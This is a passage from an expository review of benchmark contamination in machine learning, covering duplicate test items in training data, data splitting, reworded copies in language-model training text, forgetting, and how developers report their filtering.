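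Larson and Leach also checked whether models trained on the cleaned sets did worse because those sets were smaller. They added copies of the remaining training images, but no copies of test images, and accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points on each of the five datasets where it had fallen after cleaning. The number of distinct training images mattered, rather than the total.

Overlap may also have no effect if the training labels are unreliable. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, put near-duplicates of 37% of its test images back into the training data. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 percentage points when people had labelled the test images, although the model was right only about 64% of the time. It rose by 3.0 percentage points when a model had labelled them. A model that has memorised a training image gives the same label to its near-duplicates,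 even if that label is wrong, and the mistake counts as correct if the test label is wrong in the same way.

The same could happen with exam questions. A model that has memorized a wrong answer from the training copy of a question gains a point if the test key has the same error, but loses it if someone has corrected the test key.

### What observation cannot separate

Many researchers can't retrain the model they want to check. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an existing model's results on seen and clean items. The paper studies models that answer questions about digitised microscope slides of tumours. Most training sets and benchmarks in this field take their slides from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One training set, WSI-Bench, includes 92.3% of the patients in the benchmark SlideBench-VQA-TCGA.

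The audit tested WSI-LLaVA on WSI-Bench, the benchmark it was trained on, and compared its accuracy for patients who were and weren't in the training data. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published figures, treating all questions as independent.

| Questions | Patients in training | Other patients | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | +7.5 pp | −20 to +35 |
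| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | +6.3 pp | −11 to +24 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | +3.8 pp | −10 to +17 |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | +3.4 pp | −12 to +19 |

Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for patients in the training data, but every interval includes zero by a wide margin. The four subsets overlap, although the audit calls them independent and treats the agreement between their rows as its main evidence. The endometrial cancer questions are part of the third row, and a question about diagnosis can also be about either cancer. Chance results on a few clean questions could therefore shift several rows in the same direction.

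When a training set includes nearly all the patients in a benchmark, few patients outside the training set remain for comparison, so the estimate of score inflation is least precise where the inflation could be largest.

Even if the gap were measured precisely, its cause would be unclear. If the builders of the training set had left out patients with unclear medical reports, questions about those patients could be harder for any model. The overlap is also looser than in the caption study, because the training data contain the same patients but not necessarily the same questions. A model could benefit from memorising a patient's diagnosis or from recognising how a particular hospital stains and scans its slides.

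The audit also reports that the highest published scores tend to come from models with heavy overlap, but the link is weak on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA. PathGen-LLaVA had 94.3% overlap and scored 46.5%, while SlideChat had no measured patient overlap and scored 81.2%, almost as high as WSI-LLaVA's 82.5%. These models differ in much more than which patients appear in their training data.

The audit did not report whether SlideChat, which had not trained on these patients, showed the same gap between the two groups. The same gap would mean that the clean questions were harder, while no gap would make memorization a more likely explanation for WSI-LLaVA's results.

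Zhang and colleagues tried the method on captioning metrics and could check it against their retraining results. They compared Pearl's lead over an untrained judge on duplicated samples with its lead on unseen images, and found only about half of the effect that retraining had shown. They also used the method on Rigel, a metric they couldn't retrain, and found no significant inflation, but they warn that the method could have missed inflation of a few points.

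### Keeping duplicate groups in one split

The simplest remedy is to assign each duplicate group as a whole to the training, validation or test set, as *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* did. If a builder instead assigns items individually at random, with 80% going to training, a test item with one duplicate has an 80% chance of having that duplicate in the training set. With two duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 96%.

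A false match does less harm in splitting than in deletion, because both questions stay in the dataset and end up in the same split. A builder can therefore use a lower similarity threshold for splitting. But if the threshold is too low, chains of matches can link most of the dataset into one group, which can't be divided between training and test sets.

Keeping each exam or project in a single split also helps, but it doesn't remove all the duplicates. In a large collection of Java code, Allamanis estimated that 24.1% of test files would have a copy in training after a random split. Keeping each software project in one split reduced this to 8.9%. The remaining duplicates were files that programmers had copied from one project to another. Examiners similarly reuse questions from earlier exams.

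In *Empowering Smaller Models*, Syromiatnikov, Ruvinskaya and Komleva (2025) collected 2,746 questions from 49 Ukrainian school-leaving exams and removed 381 duplicates and 52 paraphrases. They then used 32 whole exams for training, 13 for validation and four for testing. If they had not removed these repeats, a question that appeared in two exams could still have ended up in both the training and test data.

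The right unit for splitting the data depends on what the score should predict. The training and test sets of the pathology benchmark WSI-VQA share no patients, but every hospital in the test set also supplied training slides. That split is suitable for predicting accuracy on new patients at the same hospitals, but predicting accuracy at a new hospital requires keeping all of each hospital's slides in one split. *E-Waste-Bench* found a smaller effect of this kind. Removing training images from the same web page as a test image lowered the score by 0.7 percentage points, although the paper's duplicate groups had not linked those images.

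### Removing copies from existing training data

When a dataset has fixed splits, a developer can delete the copies from the training data and leave the test set unchanged. New scores then remain comparable with older ones on the same items, although the older ones may be inflated. Zhang and colleagues have published lists of the duplicated samples in the caption collections so that others can remove them.

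A search for duplicates has to compare the data the model learns from. MalNet-Tiny's builders had removed duplicate program files, but 14.9% of the test images were still identical to a training image, because different files can produce the same image. Comparing exam questions by record number or web address would be a similar mistake.

The similarity threshold matters here too. *FineVision* (2025), a collection of training images for models that handle both pictures and text, compared its images with those in 66 test sets and used a cosine similarity of 0.95 to identify copies. The team chose a high value to avoid false matches. But a false match removes only one example from a large training set, while a missed copy can affect a test score, so a lower threshold may be better.

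To measure the inflation as well as prevent it, a developer needs to train two versions of the model, one with the copies and one without. The caption study suggests adding a control version, trained on data that keeps the copies but has the same amount of similar data removed, and training each version with several random seeds. This many training runs are affordable for a small model but not for most large ones.

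Someone who can't retrain the model can report the score on clean items next to the full score. Duplicates don't directly inflate the clean score, but it covers a different mix of questions. In one of the malware datasets, removing duplicates raised the largest class's share of the test set from 12.9% to 29.4%. Reporting accuracy by subject, or weighting subjects by their share of the full test, makes the two scores easier to compare.

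### Checking the few-shot examples

Even if the training data are clean, copies of test items can reach a model through few-shot prompting, in which evaluators put solved examples in the prompt. KMMLU has a separate set of five such examples for each subject.

When the examples are fixed, copies inflate scores only slightly. If one of the five examples copies one of 100 test questions in a subject, the score for that subject can rise by at most 1 pp. The risk is greater when the software selects the examples most similar to each test question from a large pool, because it will tend to pick a copy whenever the pool contains one. The model can then answer every seen item by reading the prompt, and d is the share of test items with a copy anywhere in the pool.

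An evaluator should therefore compare the whole pool with the test set, including reworded questions, and block any example in the same duplicate group as the question being asked. This kind of overlap is also the easiest to measure, because it requires no retraining. The evaluator can run the seen items twice, once with the copies in the prompt and once with the copies replaced by other examples. The model and the questions stay the same, so the change in accuracy on those items, multiplied by d, estimates the inflation.

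## Reworded test items in the training text of language models

Language models learn first from web pages, books and code (pretraining), then from smaller sets of instructions, questions and answers (post-training). Either stage can include reworded test questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting the exact questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and model-generated text that lead to the same answers.

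### Why word matching misses a paraphrase

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem on well-known benchmarks. One GSM8K question is about how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs. The paper's reworded version has the same numbers and answer, but the longest run of words it shares with the original is four. A filter that looks for thirteen shared words in a row, like the one for GPT-3, can't match the two, and lowering the threshold to four would also match a great deal of unrelated text.

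Yang and colleagues made reworded copies in bulk by having a language model reword each test question and try again if a filter still matched the new version to the original. They then tested several detection methods on pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs were a question and its reworded copy, and half were random. A filter for ten shared words found none of the reworded copies, partly because the copies had already been made to get past a filter of this kind. The result therefore doesn't show how often such a filter would miss an accidental paraphrase.

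One embedding model, with a threshold of 0.5, reached F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.99 on the English rewordings but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. An embedding search followed by a GPT-4 check of the closest matches scored at least 0.94 on both.

### How much rewordings can add

Yang and colleagues also trained models on the rewordings. Llama 2 and CodeLlama are open models from Meta. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems.

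| Benchmark | Model | Original score | After training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Chinese translations of the MMLU items also raised the score on the English test, to 80.9%. When the team reworded only the English stems and left the answer options alone, the MMLU score rose further, to 89.9%, so remembering the options word for word probably helped.

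The score gains in these experiments are close to the most that rewordings could add, because every test item had a reworded copy in the training data. For MMLU, the models trained on the copies 16 times. Yang and colleagues found reworded copies of far fewer test items in datasets that developers use for training.

| Training data | Benchmark | Test items with a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
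| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| FLAN (one subset) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

The formula from the previous section gives the most that such shares of copied items could add to a score. If a model answers 36% of clean HumanEval items correctly, copies of 12.8% of the items can add at most 8.2 percentage points. For a model that scores 55% on MMLU, copies of 0.5% of the items can add at most about 0.2 points.

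The shares may be too low, because the team checked only the closest training text for each test item in CodeAlpaca and FLAN. Copies can also come from model-generated text, not just from the web. An OpenAI model generated all of CodeAlpaca, including a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which is also a HumanEval task.

### Copies in the training data of Olmo 3

In a much larger search, Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, about 260 GB in total. This took two days on eight H100 processors. A language model then checked close matches for each MBPP and CodeForces problem.

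Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the pretraining text. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The true figures for CodeForces are probably higher, since the team searched only a sample of the text and checked a limited number of matches per problem.

However, the figures depend on the team's functional definition of a duplicate, which also covers different problems that the same algorithm solves. The team's breakdown by form counts pairs, so it doesn't give the share of problems with a close rewording. The solutions to MBPP problems are also basic functions, and any large collection of Python code will contain many of those. Finding duplicates for every problem therefore reflects the simplicity of the benchmark as much as the filtering.

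The search found no duplicates of another benchmark, MuSR, a set of long stories that a reader has to reason through. In the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a third benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. Even if the copies caused the whole rise, training on half the test added only 4.5 percentage points.

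No published filter caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs. Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8% of the CodeForces pairs, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. These figures probably understate what such filters remove from raw text, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and the search could only find copies that remained.

### Training on copies of half a benchmark

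Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of copies by fine-tuning Olmo 3, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset. They split each benchmark in half, trained on copies of one half, and tested on the original items from both halves. They used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. For the training answers, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning.

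For MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues used 250 murder mysteries in which the reader must decide which of two suspects is guilty. Each story was generated from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity. They made copies by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that don't affect the answer. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions. For ZebraLogic, they combined paraphrasing, reordering the clues and replacing one category with another, such as colours with shapes.

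They also tested each model on a control benchmark, a related test with no copies in the fine-tuning data. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
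| MuSR | rewritten copies, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR | similar texts, not copies | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | rewritten copies, four kinds | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | similar texts, not copies | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
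| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | rewritten copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | similar texts, not copies | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, and rewritten copies raised it as much as exact copies did. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark.

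The equal gains suggest that the model learned how to solve these murder mysteries, and that remembering particular stories contributed little. Olmo 3 also came close to the score of each teacher model whose reasoning it was trained on, which supports the same interpretation. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and training on its reasoning for exact copies brought Olmo 3 to 87.1% in one set of runs. With reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached 82.5%.

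The comparison with similar texts doesn't settle whether copies were necessary. The texts in the training data closest to a MuSR mystery had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so training on them shows only that loosely related text doesn't help. A better comparison would use new murder mysteries built from unrelated trees, with reasoning from the same teacher. If those also raised the score by 20 pp, the cause would be practice on this type of puzzle, and copies of test items would not be necessary.

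The flat control score is also weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

Rewritten copies hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the version that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too different from the original test. The result for exact copies is hard to interpret because about half of the test was already in Olmo 3's training data, which means many of the "unseen" items weren't new to the model.

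Training on exact copies of MBPP items mainly raised scores on those items, while training on rewritten copies raised scores on both halves of MBPP by 7 to 9 pp. The rewritten copies also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 pp, which looks like a real improvement in basic Python. These gains are imprecise because each MBPP half has only about 210 items. If we treat the two scores behind each gain as independent, the 95% interval is about −2 to +17 pp for unseen MBPP items and about +1 to +22 pp for HumanEval. Comparing the models item by item would probably narrow both intervals.

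### A test at a realistic rate

The fine-tuning data in those experiments was almost entirely copies. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which copies made up a small part of ordinary post-training data. In their MBPP search, about 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% were semantic duplicates, or about four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001).

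They applied this rate to MuSR. The clean version of the training data had 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training set. In the second version, they replaced 500 of the examples with four rewritten copies of each of 125 MuSR items. In the third, they used four exact copies of each item instead. They trained three base models on each version for ten passes through the data. The table shows each model's final gain over its clean version, in percentage points.

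| Model | Rewritten copies, seen items | Rewritten copies, unseen items | Exact copies, seen items | Exact copies, unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | +23.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | +38.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | +37.7 | +11.7 |

Rewritten copies raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 pp in all three models. The gain on seen items was only 3 to 6 pp larger than the gain on unseen items for rewritten copies, compared with 23 to 32 pp larger for exact copies. The models therefore mostly learned the answers to particular items from exact copies, whereas most of the gain from rewritten copies extended to the whole benchmark.

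The previous section's comparison of seen and clean items leaves out most of the effect if copies also raise accuracy on items that have no copy. In Qwen3-8B, that comparison alone would show an effect of about 3 pp and omit the other 10.

The result for Olmo 3 is less stable than it looks in the table. After five passes, its clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on unseen items, at 57.4% and 56.5%. The clean version then fell to 51.0% while the contaminated version rose to 62.4%. Comparing each version's better score reduces the gain from 11.4 to 5.0 pp. The significance tests compare results item by item, so they don't account for how much scores would vary between training runs. The two Qwen models provide stronger evidence, since their contaminated versions were already ahead after five passes.

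The rate of four in 10,000 may not be realistic for MuSR. It comes from MBPP, whose beginner tasks are common in any programming data. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR items and, on average, only a few per CodeForces problem. According to an appendix, MBPP items have "tens to one hundred" duplicates across the whole dataset of about 350 million texts, but a rate of four in 10,000 would mean about 140,000 duplicates. The appendix's figure may include only the duplicates among the matches that the judge checked. If it is the true total, the rate is at most about one in 3.5 million.

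The rate per item also does not show how much of the training data had changed. Because all 125 items had copies at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the examples, and each model trained on 500 of these puzzles ten times, while the clean version of the data had none. As in the first experiment, some of the gain on unseen items could come from practice with this type of puzzle. Olmo 3's actual post-training set has about two million examples, so the same proportion would mean 100,000 murder mysteries.

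The models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models tend to memorize more from each copy, but developers also train them on far more text. The experiment shows that rewritten copies can raise a score on items that nobody copied, but it doesn't establish how much they have raised any published score.

### How models forget test items

Copies of test questions that a model sees early in training may no longer affect its test scores by the end. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch and inserted exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the training text. They then compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on 10,000 others kept out of the text.

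Three things determined the effect:

- More copies increased it. A model with 350 million parameters gained 11 pp from four copies of each question and 51 pp from 144.
- Larger models gained more from the same copies. With four copies in 7 billion tokens of text, the gain was 5 pp for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 pp for one with 1.6 billion.
- More training text reduced it. Bordt and colleagues measure the amount in multiples of "Chinchilla", about 20 tokens per parameter. For the smallest model, twelve copies added 18 pp at twice that amount and nothing detectable at 15 times.

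Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies in their pretraining text may have no effect on their scores. In another run, the team inserted all the copies early and then trained the model on new text for an additional five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, the model no longer did better even on questions it had seen 144 times.

They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Training on four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. They then continued training for 13% of the time remaining in the original run, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, a gain of about 2 percentage points remained.

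Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each later step multiplies the direct contribution of an earlier one by (1 − γλ). With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 100,000 further steps leave

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05,

or 5% of the original contribution. In the experiments, models forgot the questions even faster than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

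These results don't rule out the effects that Spiesberger and colleagues found. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, and they used only exact copies because their models were too small to make much use of reworded ones. Post-training comes last, so little new text follows it to cause forgetting, and Olmo 3's post-training data contained many semantic duplicates.

Forgetting also depends on new data. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting levelled off before the advantage disappeared. The realistic-rate test repeated its 10,000 examples ten times, so the models had little opportunity to forget.

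The two studies also found different effects on unseen items. One of Bordt and colleagues' models was trained on enough copies to answer over 97% of the copied questions correctly, but it scored 42.2% on held-out questions, close to a clean model's 41.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Olmo-3-7B on exact copies. The gains on unseen MuSR items came from training on worked solutions to one narrow type of puzzle, whereas Bordt and colleagues' questions covered many subjects and had no worked solutions.

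### Duplicates between benchmarks

Bordt and colleagues first had to remove near-duplicates from the benchmarks to keep their held-out questions clean, and they found some in every benchmark. In HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, two items have correct answers describing the same person riding a board pulled by a kite. Such near-duplicates often come from one source document.

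The team compared the text of the correct answers by edit distance and removed 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and 29,756 of the 33,410 in Social IQa, a test of social reasoning. These counts greatly overstate the number of duplicates because the team chose loose matching rules, since a single missed copy could have spoiled the experiment.

After cleaning each benchmark separately, the researchers compared all seven and removed another 49 questions. For example, ARC-Easy and MMLU each have a question about what a wave transfers, and the answer to both is energy. So a model trained on one of these benchmarks would see few near-duplicates of questions in another. But the comparison relied on wording, so it would have missed most paraphrases.

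### When leaked items don't help

A model can train on a question and still answer it incorrectly. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, selected 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and trained it on 300 of them for ten passes. They repeated this with four models and two benchmarks. The models still answered some of the questions they had trained on incorrectly.

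Hidayat and colleagues suggest that training and testing involve different tasks. The models learned to predict the text of a question and its options, but were tested on choosing among the options. Training on a page that reproduces a question without marking the answer may therefore do little to raise the score.

The simulation was mainly meant to test methods for detecting leaks without access to the training data. The adopted method checks whether a model can reproduce the wording of the answer options. Its F1 scores were 82% to 88% on MMLU and 96% to 100% on HellaSwag. But it relies on exact wording, and Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on reworded questions won't complete the original text.

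Hidayat and colleagues then applied the method to all of MMLU. Accuracy on the flagged items ranged from 39% for DeepSeek-7B to 96% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures don't measure the effect of leakage, because some flagged items were false alarms. Many MMLU questions have stock options such as "True, False", which a model can reproduce without having seen the question.

They also removed the 6,547 items (47% of MMLU) that at least one model had reproduced and answered correctly. Scores fell, but removing correctly answered questions would have lowered them anyway, as with SMART filtering. The models' ranking stayed largely the same.

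### Items that appear online

When outsiders can't search a model's training data, they can search the web as a rough substitute. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks and had a language model judge whether the results contained the question. They found 47% of the items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 45% of those from MMLU. Benchmarks based on student exams had more items online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites.

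Ten models averaged 85% accuracy on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the rest. On TruthfulQA, they averaged 76% on the items found online and 78% on the rest. Accuracy was lower on the items found online in eight of the 12 benchmarks, but the average across all 12 was 78% for those items and 76% for the others. Leaving out the items found online did not change the ranking of the ten models.

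Search results are an imprecise guide to which questions were in a model's training data. A question can be online without being in that data, and popular exam questions may be easier than others. The search had a precision of 0.86 and an F1 score of 0.68, which implies a recall of about 56%, so the "not found" group contains many questions that are online. This would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. The method also ignores paraphrases.

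Researchers who write a new test don't have to decide which items a model has seen. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA and compared scores on the old and new sets. To check that the sets were equally hard, they tested three models that predate TruthfulQA and found no significant difference in scores. People and a trained classifier also couldn't reliably tell the two sets apart.

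Among 20 later models, some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 points for GPT-3.5. This gap includes every effect of publication, such as exact copies, reworded copies and any tuning developers did with the benchmark in mind, so we can't tell how much came from reworded copies.

Haimes and colleagues found large gaps on TruthfulQA, whereas Balepur and colleagues found no advantage for the items their search turned up. The studies tested different models, but both results could be correct. The whole benchmark has been public since its release, so models may also have seen the items that the search missed. Comparing items within a benchmark can't reveal an advantage they all share.

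### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the filtering that developers described for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares wording. Those that looked for shared runs of words used runs of 10 to 20 words. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic filter, and it did not explain how the filter worked.

Developers discuss the problem more openly in their 2026 system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company filters its training data but considers some leakage inevitable. For images, the company uses perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. For other benchmarks, its checks depend on whether it can construct new versions of equal difficulty.

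One of these checks concerns SWE-bench, in which models fix errors in real software. Another Claude model compares each fix with the official solution and rates how likely the first model is to have memorised that solution. According to *Section 6*, from the same notes, Mythos Preview's improvement remained at every cut-off Anthropic used to remove suspicious items. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

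Such a check can recognise a fix that closely follows the official one. It is worse at detecting what a model learned from similar problems, because the resulting fix may look original.

Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, a copy of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's methods for cleaning training data. Deduplication removes repeats within the training data, so it doesn't remove a test question that appears there only once unless the developer also compares the data with the test.

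Developers can also report results on exams held after they collected the training data. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% and its predecessor 69.3%. The exam's date rules out copies of its questions in the training data, reworded or not. The commentary concludes that the date rules out contamination, but older problems with the same solution could still have been in the data, and those would count as semantic duplicates under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition.

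### Control benchmarks and new items

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside each main benchmark. If training raises the main score but not the control score, the gain may be specific to the main benchmark. The model must score well above chance on the control, which it did not do on TrueDetective. The control must also be free of copies. If scores rise on both MBPP and HumanEval, the model may have become better at programming, or its training data may have contained copies of items from both. Yang and colleagues found copies of HumanEval items in several of the datasets they searched.

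They also recommend benchmarks that builders update continuously or sample from a growing pool of items. Yang and colleagues had earlier proposed new, single-use exams based on sources such as weekly programming contests. New items keep a model from benefiting from questions it has already seen, but it can still benefit from practice on the same type of question. In the MuSR experiments, a new set of murder mysteries would probably have shown nearly the same gain as the old one.

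The two remedies, new items and a control, work best together. Suppose further training raises a model's score from 60% to 80% on a public test, from 60% to 72% on new items of the same kind and difficulty, and from 55% to 56% on a control. About 8 pp of the public gain then comes from the particular items in the public test, since the score on new items rose by only 12 pp. Most of that 12 pp reflects a skill that hardly extends beyond this type of question, rather than a broad improvement, because the control score barely changed.

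New items also have to match the old ones in difficulty, which takes a lot of work to check, and they don't stay new for long. Haimes and colleagues consider their rebuilt set reliable only for models whose training data ends before January 2024, when parts of the set went online. They suggest that builders withhold part of a benchmark from the start and regularly compare scores on the public and private parts. Each group of duplicates should stay in one part, as with training and test splits.
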